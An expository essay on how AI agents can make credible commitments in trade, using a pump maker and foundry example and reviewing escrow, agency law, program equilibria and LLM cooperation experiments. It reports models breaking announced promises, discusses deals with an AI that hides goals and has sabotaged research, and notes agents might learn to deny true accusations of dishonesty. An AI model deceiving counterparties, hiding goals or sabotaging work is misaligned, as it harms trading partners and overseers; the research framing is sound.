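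*When Agents Lie* (2026), by the same researchers, let three models choose their own announcements in groups of five that played ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but it broke its word 61.9% of the time in a game where one volunteer has to give up some reward for the benefit of all. In a third game, diners split a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each of them to order the expensive dish. Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round of this game and 6% in the second, then settled between 12% and 28%. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% in every round. Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.4% overall, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which was good for everybody.

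These models are older than today's, and they faced no penalty for breaking their announcements, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would break a supply contract. The variation between games is more informative, because it suggests that the pump maker cannot infer from two years of honest invoices how the foundry's agent will behave in a shortage, when the temptation is different.

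Repeated dealing adds some protection against cheating, but when iron prices double within weeks, the gain from breaking a promise could exceed the value of future business. The parties may then need an outsider to enforce the promise.

### Deposits held by a third party

In escrow, an independent third party holds money and releases it only under agreed conditions. Suppose breaking the promise would earn the foundry 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2, and the pump maker detects half of all breaches. If the foundry forfeits a deposit *D* whenever it is caught, it loses *D*/2 on average by cheating, so the deposit must be at least 4 to offset the gain. In general, the deposit must be at least the gain from a breach divided by the chance of detection.

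The same calculation works in money. In the earlier price example, a shortage let the foundry gain $20,000 a month by breaking the understanding ($10 on each of 2,000 housings). At a 50% chance of detection, the deposit has to be $40,000. If the third party checks only after three months, the foundry could gain $60,000 by then, and the deposit would have to be $120,000.

An honest foundry can lose its deposit too. With the earlier figures, it is late in 10% of months and a cheating one in 60%. If every late delivery costs the deposit, cheating adds 0.6*D* − 0.1*D* = *D*/2 to the expected loss, so the deposit again has to be at least 4 points. An honest foundry then loses 0.4 points a month on average and has to top up the deposit after each loss. The two companies together still lose less than they would by suspending trade, because a forfeited deposit can go to the pump maker, while a suspension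 destroys value for both. But a pump maker that receives the money has a reason to allege breaches, so somebody else should judge whether a breach occurred.

The deposit only has to cover the part of the temptation that future business does not. In the last month no future business remains, so the third party should keep the money until the pump maker has checked the final delivery. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could credibly promise restraint in using powerful AI, describes a similar problem. If the escrow repays the deposit on a schedule, the government could wait for its money and then break the promise. A politically feasible deposit may also be small next to the benefits of powerful AI, and a country with such AI might be able to steal the deposit back. Only the first of these problems applies to a foundry with $40,000 at a bank.

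*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for using such arrangements with AI agents. If a client orders a report, holding the fee in escrow until delivery is enough. If the agent needs the client's money before anyone can check the result, as in currency trading, the client could lose far more than the fee. For such jobs, the standard adds an underwriter, who charges a premium, may demand collateral from the agent's provider, and compensates the client for agreed kinds of failure. The pump maker might want similar cover, since an idle assembly line could cost it more than the missing castings.

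Somebody also has to check whether the work was done. CryptoSlate, a news site about digital currencies, points out that Google's payment protocol for agents proves what an agent had permission to spend, but not that the work was completed.

### Liability of the principal

Most companies rely on contract law, under which the damages a court may award serve the same purpose as a deposit. This works only if the agent's promise binds its principal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a human agent's promise binds the principal if the principal gave the agent authority, or if the principal's words or conduct led the other party reasonably to believe that it had. Principals who want to escape liability usually argue that the agent was never theirs or went beyond its authority. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) notes that if the law always favoured principals, they could keep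 the profitable contracts their agents made and disavow the bad ones.

How these rules apply to software is less clear. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents in the legal sense under common law. Countries can address this by statute instead. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template from the United Nations' trade law commission, has one article on who is responsible for an automated system's actions and another on unexpected actions. It has no force until a country enacts it.

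The pump maker and the foundry can state in their main contract which promises the agents may make and up to what value, without waiting for their legislatures to act. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft standard terms for contracts between businesses, but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

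Liability gives the foundry a reason to keep its word, but its agent may still make a mistake or follow a fraudulent email. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) adds that giving an AI agent legal obligations of its own would not by itself make it care about a breach. The foundry therefore has to instruct and supervise its agent so that the agent keeps the foundry's promises.

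### A trusted intermediary

Ciliberto and colleagues propose to prevent breaches by running the agent inside a program called the Airlock, which controls its access to tools. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if it fails. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, so the parties only need to trust a fairly simple program.

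In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the passport only to the consulate. The agency gets €300 from escrow once its agent proves it has finished the job. If the agent tries to book a hotel rated below 7 that pays the agency a commission, the Airlock rejects the booking based on the rating, without needing evidence of the motive.

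The foundry could accept a similar rule against confirming sales to anyone else while the pump maker's order is unfilled. The rule would bind every model the foundry used, but it would not stop a sales manager from selling castings by telephone. The parties would also have to write their agreement in a formal language and choose an expert in advance to settle questions of judgement. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement cannot correct a contract whose terms are wrong.

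### Programs that can read each other

Two programs can also make credible promises without an intermediary or the prospect of future business if each can read the other's code before acting. Suppose both companies submit a program to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and both choose "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect". Each gets 3 points. If one company switched to any other program, the other company's program would defect and the switcher would get at most 1 point, so neither gains by switching. Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium in 2004, though *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the program itself back to a paper from 1984.

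The arrangement breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding even a comment to one program would make the other defect. A program called FairBot, from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), avoids this by cooperating if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

Two FairBots cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so P is true. Under Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. A proof of P therefore exists, and both programs cooperate.

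The agents in the supply relationship are language models, whose parameters nobody can read in this way. But the agents can still write short programs that others can read. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was correct about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones.

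The foundry could publish the program that allocates castings in a shortage, and the pump maker's agent could check that it puts the pump maker first. The pump maker would also need evidence that the foundry uses this program. To get such evidence, The Airlock relies on remote attestation, a technique for checking which software a distant computer is running.

### When the AI itself is a party

The promises discussed so far were made by companies. A developer might also want to make a deal with an AI model that has goals of its own, for example by paying it to reveal that it has sabotaged research. Such a deal can fail at several points.

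The developer first has to find a model that has something to offer and is not yet powerful enough to take what it wants. Models may meet both conditions only briefly if capabilities grow quickly. The two sides then have to agree on terms, but a model may expect its developer to train away any hidden goals it admits to. The developer could reduce this risk by telling every model to bargain as if it had hidden goals, so that bargaining alone doesn't reveal whether a model has them.

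Neither side can easily verify what the other offers. People can check a model's evidence of past sabotage fairly soon, but not its promise never to seize power. The model may be unable to tell a real offer from a test, since the developer controls both its training and what it sees. Payment is also uncertain, because an AI cannot legally own property and people could take the money back. Small payments that the model can use immediately avoid some of this problem.

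These doubts mostly mean that the developer has to offer more. Suppose a developer offers a model a payment worth 10, and the model estimates a 60% chance that the offer is real and, if it is, a 50% chance that payment follows. The offer is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3. A model that could get 4 by refusing would turn it down. It would accept an offer of 14, which is worth 4.2, if the developer were willing to pay that much. This conclusion is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares's view, mainly because the model delivers something people can check at once. Their objection still applies to any promise about what a superintelligence will do later.

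### Who has to keep the promise after a change

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a weaker AI may not be able to bind its smarter successor, much as most adults do not feel obliged to keep promises they made at the age of four. The foundry in the supply relationship still owes the castings if it replaces the model, rewrites the instructions or hires another firm to run the agent. For the promise to be kept, though, the new agent has to find it and interpret it as the old one did. In *When Agents Lie*, some models treated announcements as binding and others did not. When the researchers mixed models in one group, the resulting gaps in payoffs lasted for all ten rounds. A new model at the foundry might likewise treat "we will supply you first" as a courtesy.

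A precise record of the promise would help. Tang and colleagues use a six-part definition of a commitment that fits the foundry's promise well. The foundry, rather than its agent, owes the pump maker first claim on castings if they run short, until the five-year agreement ends or the pump maker releases the foundry sooner. A new manager at the foundry who reads the record can see that changing the agent's instructions does not cancel the promise. If another firm takes over the agent, the foundry has to make sure the record moves with it.

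Reputation also has to survive such changes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reputation depends on a persistent identity, since an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new identity. Attaching the record to the foundry solves this, but a five-year record built up by five models is better evidence about the foundry's supervision than about its newest model. The pump maker could ask to be told of each model change and watch the first few orders after it more closely.

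### Committing too early or too rigidly

An agent that can make binding commitments can also commit to the wrong thing. DiGiovanni's 2026 analysis for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, divides bargaining between two AIs into two phases. In the first, each AI can commit to part of its future conduct, open or close channels for learning about the other's commitments, or prepare further. The second begins once each knows exactly which procedure the other will follow. They then exchange demands and either agree or fall back on their outside options.

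The two agents risk committing to incompatible demands. During the shortage, a housing is worth $100 to the pump maker and $90 elsewhere. If the pump maker's agent has bound itself to pay no more than $93 and the foundry's agent to accept no less than $97, they lose the $10 gain on every housing. Each agent had a reason to commit early, because the other may have to give way if it learns of the commitment in time.

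An agent can protect itself by refusing to receive messages until it is ready to make a more considered commitment, because the other side gains nothing from a threat the agent never receives. But if both agents do this, each may commit without knowing what the other has committed to. Conditional commitments are safer. The pump maker's agent could insist on $93 unless the foundry's agent has made an incompatible demand, in which case both would accept $95. DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and leaves out reputation, so the model shows how such failures could happen but not how common they would be.

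Rigid promises can also cause problems when something unforeseen happens. If the foundry's agent has promised first claim to two customers and software enforces both promises, neither may get any castings. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that people approve irreversible or high-value commitments, and that contracts name arbitrators and allow a cancellation period. These safeguards work only as fast as people do, and they weaken the promise. If the foundry may cancel for any reason, the pump maker has very little assurance of getting its castings when iron prices jump.

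## What studies of people show about trust that lasts

Deposits, courts and the prospect of future orders can stop the foundry from cheating even if the pump maker believes it would cheat at the first safe opportunity. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) would call this cooperation without trust. Their paper, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) makes a similar distinction and prefers the word "assurance" for promises that people keep only because breaking them would go badly.

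The pump maker needs some trust as well, because it cannot check everything the foundry tells it, such as the story about the furnace.

### Ability, integrity and benevolence

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier research on trust and concluded that three qualities explain most of what makes a party trustworthy. Judging each quality requires different evidence.

Ability is skill in a particular kind of work. The pump maker can judge a foundry's casting from results, such as the share of housings that pass inspection, but a foundry that casts well may still be bad at forecasting its delivery dates.

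Integrity means holding to principles that the other party finds acceptable. Evidence of it includes consistent conduct, actions that match words, and credible reports from others who have dealt with the party. Consistency alone is not enough, because a company that takes advantage of its partners whenever it can is predictable but not trustworthy.

Benevolence is a wish to help a particular partner for reasons other than profit. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor who helps a junior colleague without being required to or rewarded for it. The foundry might show benevolence by warning the pump maker of a coming shortage, even though the warning gives the pump maker time to find another supplier.

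The paper proposes that integrity matters most early on, when a newcomer can ask others about a partner but has seen little of how that partner treats it, and that benevolence matters more as the two sides deal with each other. Before people have any evidence about a partner, they rely on their general inclination to trust, which differs from person to person. An AI agent would presumably get this inclination from its training and instructions.

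Two of the researchers later tested part of the proposed model in a 14-month field study, Mayer and Davis (1999), *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*. Employees trusted top management more after the company introduced an appraisal system they found more acceptable, and their views of management's ability, benevolence and integrity accounted for the link. Employees judging their managers differ from companies judging their suppliers, so the study is better evidence for separating these three factors than for how much each one matters in trade.

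The division helps diagnose problems. Three late deliveries could mean that the foundry maintains its furnace badly, that it served a bigger customer first, or that it invented the furnace story. More frequent maintenance would fix only the first.

### How companies use their contracts

Businesses in long relationships seem to refer little to their contracts. Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin. Under contract law, a buyer who cancelled an order owed the seller its expenses so far plus the lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents he asked expected to cancel freely if they paid for major expenses such as scrapped steel, and all 17 sales staff said they often had to accept this. None of the 12 purchasing agents and ten sales managers he asked about disputes had been involved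 in a contract case that went through trial.

Often the two sides had not agreed on terms. Buyers sent order forms with their own conditions on the back, sellers replied with forms that contradicted them, and a clerk with 100 to 500 forms to check each day compared only the fronts. One packaging manufacturer audited its orders and found that 75% of those sampled from 1953 and 59.5% of those sampled from 1956 lacked agreed terms or a binding contract.

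Other pressures kept people to their word. Salesmen had to face angry customers when a delivery was late, so they pressed their own production staff to deliver on time. Some salesmen had dealt with the same purchasing agent for five to 25 years. Some buyers sent "report cards" to a supplier's top management, and word of bad conduct spread through trade associations and country clubs. Macaulay also observed that buyers who might face a shortage needed to build up goodwill with their suppliers. The pump maker did this when it waived the penalty in the second year.

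The sample was small and weighted toward machinery makers, and Macaulay called the findings tentative. Companies did negotiate carefully when one failure could be ruinous, as with custom-built machines. In Indisputably's *Stone Soup Mini-Course*, Macaulay writes that many later studies of manufacturers and suppliers largely support his article. This is Macaulay's assessment of his own work, and the same post names a critic who disagreed.

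The pump maker still needs a detailed contract. For *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, Poppo and Zenger (2002) surveyed managers about how they bought information services. They found that more customised contracts went together with closer cooperation, the opposite of what we would expect if contracts crowded out trust. The combination of the two also helped to explain better results.

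Zenger explains the pattern in WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*. Putting as much as possible in writing leaves less to take on trust, which makes it easier to start trusting. Managers in an established relationship say the contract doesn't matter because it no longer does, although it may have been vital at the beginning. This explanation would reconcile the survey with Macaulay's interviews. However, this kind of survey cannot show that contracts cause trust, because important purchases may get both more legal work and more personal attention. Research on other kinds of outsourcing has also found trust replacing some contract terms.

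Zenger thinks contracts also make it easier to leave. Companies that rely on personal ties alone find it hard to move to a better partner. The pump maker's new manager, who wants a second supplier, would welcome a clause that sets how much notice the foundry must get.

An AI agent can read the back of all 500 forms, so it would find conflicts that the clerk never saw. Raising every conflict might do harm, since Macaulay's interviewees thought that anyone who quoted contract clauses at a partner would soon lose that partner's business. They also thought that arguing over remote contingencies could delay or prevent a sale. Even if agents can read the terms with little effort, leaving some terms vague still helps to avoid irritating the other person.

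### Understanding the same promise

One lawyer Macaulay interviewed was tired of hearing "We can trust old Max" when the real problem was to reach an agreement that both sides understood. Gibbons and Henderson call this the problem of clarity, which is whether both sides understand a promise in the same way. They distinguish it from credibility, which is whether the other side will believe the promise. They argue that a party could in principle become credible at once, but clarity may take time.

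Their example is the Swiss bank Credit Suisse, which took control of the American investment bank First Boston. For two years the whole industry did badly, and First Boston's bankers received low bonuses, similar to those at rival banks. In the third year First Boston did better than before but worse than its rivals. Credit Suisse paid bonuses higher than in the first two years but lower than its rivals' bonuses, and many prominent bankers left. The bankers had understood the policy as matching the market, and the owners as paying for performance. Nobody noticed the difference in the first two years because both policies led to the same bonuses.

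Even after decades of good relations, a company and its workers may not have settled what would be fair in a new situation. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, paid its workers in Cleveland a discretionary bonus that on average roughly equalled their piece-rate pay. Then the company expanded abroad and lost so much money there that it made an overall loss, even though Cleveland had record earnings. Nobody had ever needed to ask whether a fair bonus depended on Cleveland's profits or the whole company's. Lincoln went by Cleveland's profits and borrowed money to pay the bonus.

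The foundry's promise has the same weakness. "We will supply you first if castings run short" could mean that the pump maker gets all 2,000 housings before anyone else gets one, or that every customer's order is cut to 60% and the pump maker's is filled first each week. Both readings lead to the same deliveries until there is a shortage, so two years of punctual deliveries don't show which one the foundry means. If it cuts the pump maker's order to 1,200 housings in the third year, it may believe that it is keeping its word.

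Broader wording might help, and Frydlinger and Hart recommended writing guiding principles into the contract for a related reason. In *Building an Equilibrium*, Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on 121 pairs of buyers and sellers. Each pair chatted for 15 minutes and could write a non-binding agreement. In every round, the seller then chose a quality from 0 to 10, which cost up to 40 points to provide, while the buyer chose a price. The players knew the game would change after five rounds, but not how.

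Most pairs agreed on a rule, such as top quality for 70 points. Top quality was worth 100 points to the buyer, so this rule would give each side 30. The change then doubled that value, so at the old price the buyer would make 130 points and the seller still 30. In some rounds the buyer also had an attractive offer from elsewhere. A rule that sets the price at 70 points doesn't cover this situation, but under a principle such as sharing the gains equally, the price would rise.

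Among the 60 pairs who received no advice, only 30% had agreed on a principle. After the change, the pairs with a principle earned 1,752 points on average, compared with 1,348 for pairs with only a rule. In the pairs with a principle, both players more often did what they thought their agreement required in the new situation. This difference was clearer than the difference in how often the two players agreed on what it required, which was not significant.

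The researchers advised the other 61 pairs to think about general principles. The share of pairs with a principle rose to 85%, but average earnings after the change hardly moved. Sellers delivered better quality at first, while some buyers paid less than the sellers expected. Among the advised pairs that began the new phase with top quality, average quality stayed at 9.4 when the first price met the seller's expectation and fell to 6.6 when it did not.

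So the pairs who thought of a principle unprompted may simply have been better partners. Prompting an AI agent to agree on principles is much like the researchers' advice. It would probably produce a principle in the contract, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that this alone would improve cooperation. The pump maker's agent might do more good by working through a case with the foundry, such as how many housings the pump maker would get if output fell to 60%.

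A long record of cooperation can also hide why the cooperation lasted. Gibbons and Henderson point out that when all goes well, newcomers never see how tempting it was for the other side to defect, or what would have happened if it had. Five years of delivery notes would show a new model that the housings arrived on time, but unless somebody had written it down, not that the foundry once turned down a premium so that it could deliver them.

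### How one negotiation affects the next

People's satisfaction with one negotiation can carry over into the next. In a 2010 experiment, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft had people negotiate twice and measured how satisfied they were after the first round, including with the relationship and how they had been treated. The more satisfied negotiators did better in the second round, individually and jointly, even when the researchers controlled for the first round's economic result. Satisfaction also predicted whether people wanted to negotiate with the same counterpart again, while the economic result did not. A pump maker's agent that pushes for the best possible price every January could therefore lose money by the fifth year.

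*An Effective Conversation Tactic for Creating Value over Repeated Negotiations*, by Mell, Lucas and Gratch, tested a more deliberate way of linking negotiations. Business schools teach a method called favours and ledgers, in which one side asks for an unfair deal now and promises the other a better one later, and both keep an informal tally of who owes what. The researchers built a computer agent that used this method. They recruited 269 people online and kept the 167 who passed their attention checks. All of them knew they were dealing with a computer.

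The agent made take-it-or-leave-it offers in the first four rounds. The table gives the points for the first two, and rounds three and four repeated them.

| Round | Outcome | Person's points | Agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person accepts the offer | 1 | 32 |
| 1 | Person refuses | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | Person accepts a good offer | 32 | 1 |
| 2 | Person accepts a poor offer | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | Person refuses | 8 | 2 |

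Someone who looks at each round separately should refuse the first offer, since refusing earns 2 points instead of 1. Two refusals leave each side with 10 points over the two rounds. If the person does the favour and the agent returns it, each side gets 33.

The agent had four versions. Two asked for the first deal as a favour and said they would "really owe you one". One of these then made a good offer, and the other made a poor one. The remaining two versions never mentioned favours, and one made the same good offer while the other made the same poor one.

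Only 73 of the 167 people accepted the first offer. Among them, those the agent had asked for a favour were significantly more likely to accept both deals in rounds three and four. Explaining the exchange therefore helped people see a benefit that was not obvious from the offers alone. People who had done the favour and got nothing in return were less willing to accept the next request.

Cheating can quickly stop being worthwhile. If the agent fails to repay a favour, it gains 7 points in the second round if the person accepts the poor offer, but only 1 if the person refuses. It loses 24 points in the third round if the person then turns down its next request. Over those two rounds, the agent comes out ahead by cheating only if this lowers its chance of another favour by less than 7/24, or about 29 percentage points. If the person refuses the poor offer, which is the person's better choice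 on points, the limit is about 4 percentage points.

In the fifth round, the person made the offer and the agent accepted any offer it received. People who had earlier heard talk of favours found deals worth 25.03 of a possible 32 points to the two sides together, compared with 22.19 for the others. This held even when the agent had not repaid them. But agents that had made good offers earlier received more of the points than other agents.

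The experiment shows that people can hold a broken promise against a machine, but the stakes were tiny. Points bought only lottery tickets for $10 gift cards, and granting the favour meant giving up a single point, whereas the pump maker gave up a real penalty for the foundry's promise. The experiment also dates from 2015 and used fixed sentences, so people may respond differently to an agent that can argue its case.

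### Repairing trust after a breach

The California agent never apologised or tried to make amends. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow studied how people's trust recovers, using a game in which one player passes money to another, the money grows, and the receiver decides how much to return. After a run of selfish behaviour, the receiver began to return a fair share. Trust recovered if the receiver had only been selfish, and a promise to change sped up the recovery. Trust never fully recovered if the receiver had also deceived the other player, even after an apology, a promise and a series of fair returns.

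This evidence suggests that the foundry's lie about a broken furnace could damage the pump maker's trust more than the late castings did. If the foundry had admitted that it overbooked its production, it could have repaired that trust by delivering on time. But if the pump maker finds out in the fourth year that the furnace never broke, three years of good deliveries may not be enough to repair it.

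The best response also depends on which kind of failure the other side suspects. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim and colleagues showed people a recorded job interview with an accountant who had been accused of filing an incorrect tax return, either out of ignorance of the tax rules or deliberately to please a client. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was ignorance, but less when it was dishonesty. People seem to treat one incompetent act as a lapse anyone might have, but one dishonest act as a sign of character, so admitting to it confirms that the person is dishonest.

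This result is a problem for designers of AI agents, because an agent rewarded for keeping its counterpart's trust might learn to deny every accusation of dishonesty, including the true ones. Kim and colleagues also found that when evidence of guilt emerged later, people trusted those who had apologised more than those who had denied wrongdoing. Such evidence has more time to emerge over five years than in a single interview, so denial is riskier for the foundry than for the accountant. The pump maker's agent should not take a confident denial as evidence of innocence.

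### Signs of good intent that cost a machine nothing

People often judge others' intentions by what they give up. A salesman who drives to a customer after a late delivery and listens to complaints for an hour has given up a morning and some comfort. His visit suggests that he values the relationship and will probably press the factory to avoid another late delivery. An AI agent can write an equally contrite message to forty customers in a minute, so it gives up almost nothing for each one. Long explanations, quick replies, expressions of regret and remembered birthdays all become weaker evidence of benevolence once a machine can produce them with almost no effort.

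In the favour experiment, a few stock sentences from a program changed how well people bargained, even when the program did not do what it had said it would. A person dealing with the foundry's agent could easily give too much weight to its tone.

The foundry's own spending reveals its priorities as well as it did before. If it spends $6,000 on a weekend shift to replace the late castings, the expense is equally good evidence whether a manager or an agent ordered it. The pump maker could judge every attempt to repair trust by what the foundry gave up.

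Personal ties will be harder to replace. In the companies Macaulay studied, much of the pressure to perform came through people who had known each other for years and disliked letting each other down. A model that is used for about a year cannot form such ties, and nobody knows whether anything like embarrassment would affect how it behaves. Repeat orders and supplier report cards still work, because they affect the company whichever model it uses. Each company could also keep a person who knows their counterpart at the other, and either agent could call on these two people when a dispute depends on whether somebody acted in good faith.

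## Experiments on repetition, reputation and contracts

The pressures that keep human traders honest may not work on language models. Researchers test this by having models play games for points. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of securing cooperation by having six language models play five games and changing only the arrangement around each game, such as whether the players would meet again or could sign a contract.

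The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned in writing before it answered. Each was prompted to maximise its own points, and they made over 50,000 decisions in total.

Four of the games are social dilemmas, in which players who each pursue their own points all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. One is the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three players can each put a point into a common pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally, so a player gets back only half of what it puts in. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense, which tempts them to undercut each other down to 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to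 share the returns. The fifth game, the stag hunt, has no such temptation, because each player does best by cooperating as long as the other does too.

### How the arrangements work

Under repetition, the same players meet again with 80% probability after each round, and they can see the last three rounds.

In the reputation setup, players get a new random partner every round. The simpler version shows a player what its partner did in recent rounds with others. The fuller version also shows what those others had done before, what their own partners had done, and so on. In theory, this extra history helps players tell a partner who defected to punish a known cheat from one who was cheating.

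Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party that follows a published rule. A good rule for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate for both players if both delegate and, if only one delegates, to defect for that player. Under this rule, a player never earns less by delegating than by deciding for themselves.

A contract adds payments between the players that depend on what they do. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore earns one extra point whatever the other player does. If the pump maker and the foundry sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2 points, cooperating earns one point more than defecting, whatever the other player does.

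| What they do | Points without the contract (pump maker, foundry) | Points with the contract (pump maker, foundry) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only the foundry defects | 0, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Only the pump maker defects | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

With the contract, each side earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other. Neither pays anything if both cooperate. Any payment above 1 point would also make cooperating the better choice.

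The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, all players voted on the proposals, and the game used the winner. A contract took effect only if everyone signed it.

### Which arrangements worked

Tewolde and colleagues scale the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. The last column of the table gives their averages, and the other columns show the payoffs they report for each game, converted to the same scale.

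| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, simpler version | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
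| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Without any arrangement, the newer models nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

Contracts did best overall, but almost all of their lead over repetition came from the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Repetition did better than contracts in the trust game and nearly as well in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, one side depends on the other to share a gain. This is arguably the closest of the four games to a supply relationship, so the average may understate how much repeated business can help the pump maker.

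In the stag hunt, where full cooperation earns 5 points, the order was almost reversed. Players averaged 4.96 and 4.89 points under the two versions of reputation, 4.79 under repetition and 4.33 under contracts, compared with 3.67 under no arrangement. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to cooperate even with contracts, perhaps because the contracts made a simple situation harder to understand.

One agent can also do badly when the average payoff is high. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.85 points, less than the 1 point that everyone gets if nobody contributes, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Both figures are very noisy because each combination of models played only three times. Still, a principal should check its own agent's payoff as well as the average.

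### Why more history made reputation worse

Every arrangement in the table can support full cooperation in theory, so the models must have used some of them badly. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts and mediators are easier to understand. A contract states what a player will gain or lose by each action. A player who sees a partner's history has to predict the partner's behavior from it and work out how future partners will interpret the player's own next move. The fuller version of reputation puts the useful facts inside nested lists of who played whom, and Tewolde suspects that the extra detail became clutter.

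The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Under reputation, 58% of it dealt with uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other arrangement. The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. When the researchers showed two past rounds instead of three in the fuller version, the score in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 0.36 to 0.54. Showing four rounds gave 0.41, so the score did not fall steadily as the models saw more history.

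Contracts could do better than repetition among strangers even if every model understood both arrangements perfectly. A good contract makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other player does, while a player in a repeated game has to expect the other to reciprocate. Tewolde also cautions that the study tested only one or two versions of each arrangement. The players had no way to agree on what counts as good conduct, and a reputation system that let them do so might work much better.

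### When successful models spread

Companies will probably replace agents that earn little. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and increasing the share of those that earned more over 1,000 steps. Without an arrangement, the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021 because GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, died out. The score rose from 0.587 to 0.992 with repetition, from 0.695 to 1.000 with mediation, and from 0.801 to 0.999 with contracts. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation because players in that experiment do not stay in fixed pairings.

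Repetition therefore worked poorly largely because of the mix of players. Once the models that handled it badly were gone, the rest cooperated almost perfectly without enforcement. However, no model learned anything during the simulation. The result is encouraging for a market as a whole, but the pump maker has to deal with whatever agent the foundry uses this year.

### Grudges in long games

CoopEval's players never saw more than four past rounds. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds and let them see up to 80 past rounds. They tested seven freely downloadable models in four games. As the visible history grew, cooperation stayed at 95% or more in 10 of the 28 model-game combinations and declined in the other 18. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see two past rounds, but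 in 21% when it could see 80.

The researchers think an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that the record of both, which stays in view for dozens of rounds, makes further defection more likely. To test whether the record's length was the cause, they kept 80 rounds of the trust game in view but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the decline came from the record's contents rather than its length.

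This complicates the argument that a reliable memory deters cheating, because a relationship may never recover if an agent reconsiders every old breach each month. The pump maker could mark the three late deliveries as settled and record the promise it received in return. Its agent could then hold the foundry to that promise without punishing it again for the lateness. Liu and colleagues leave testing such selective records to future work.

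### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports that the early language models Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Later reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, cooperated less.

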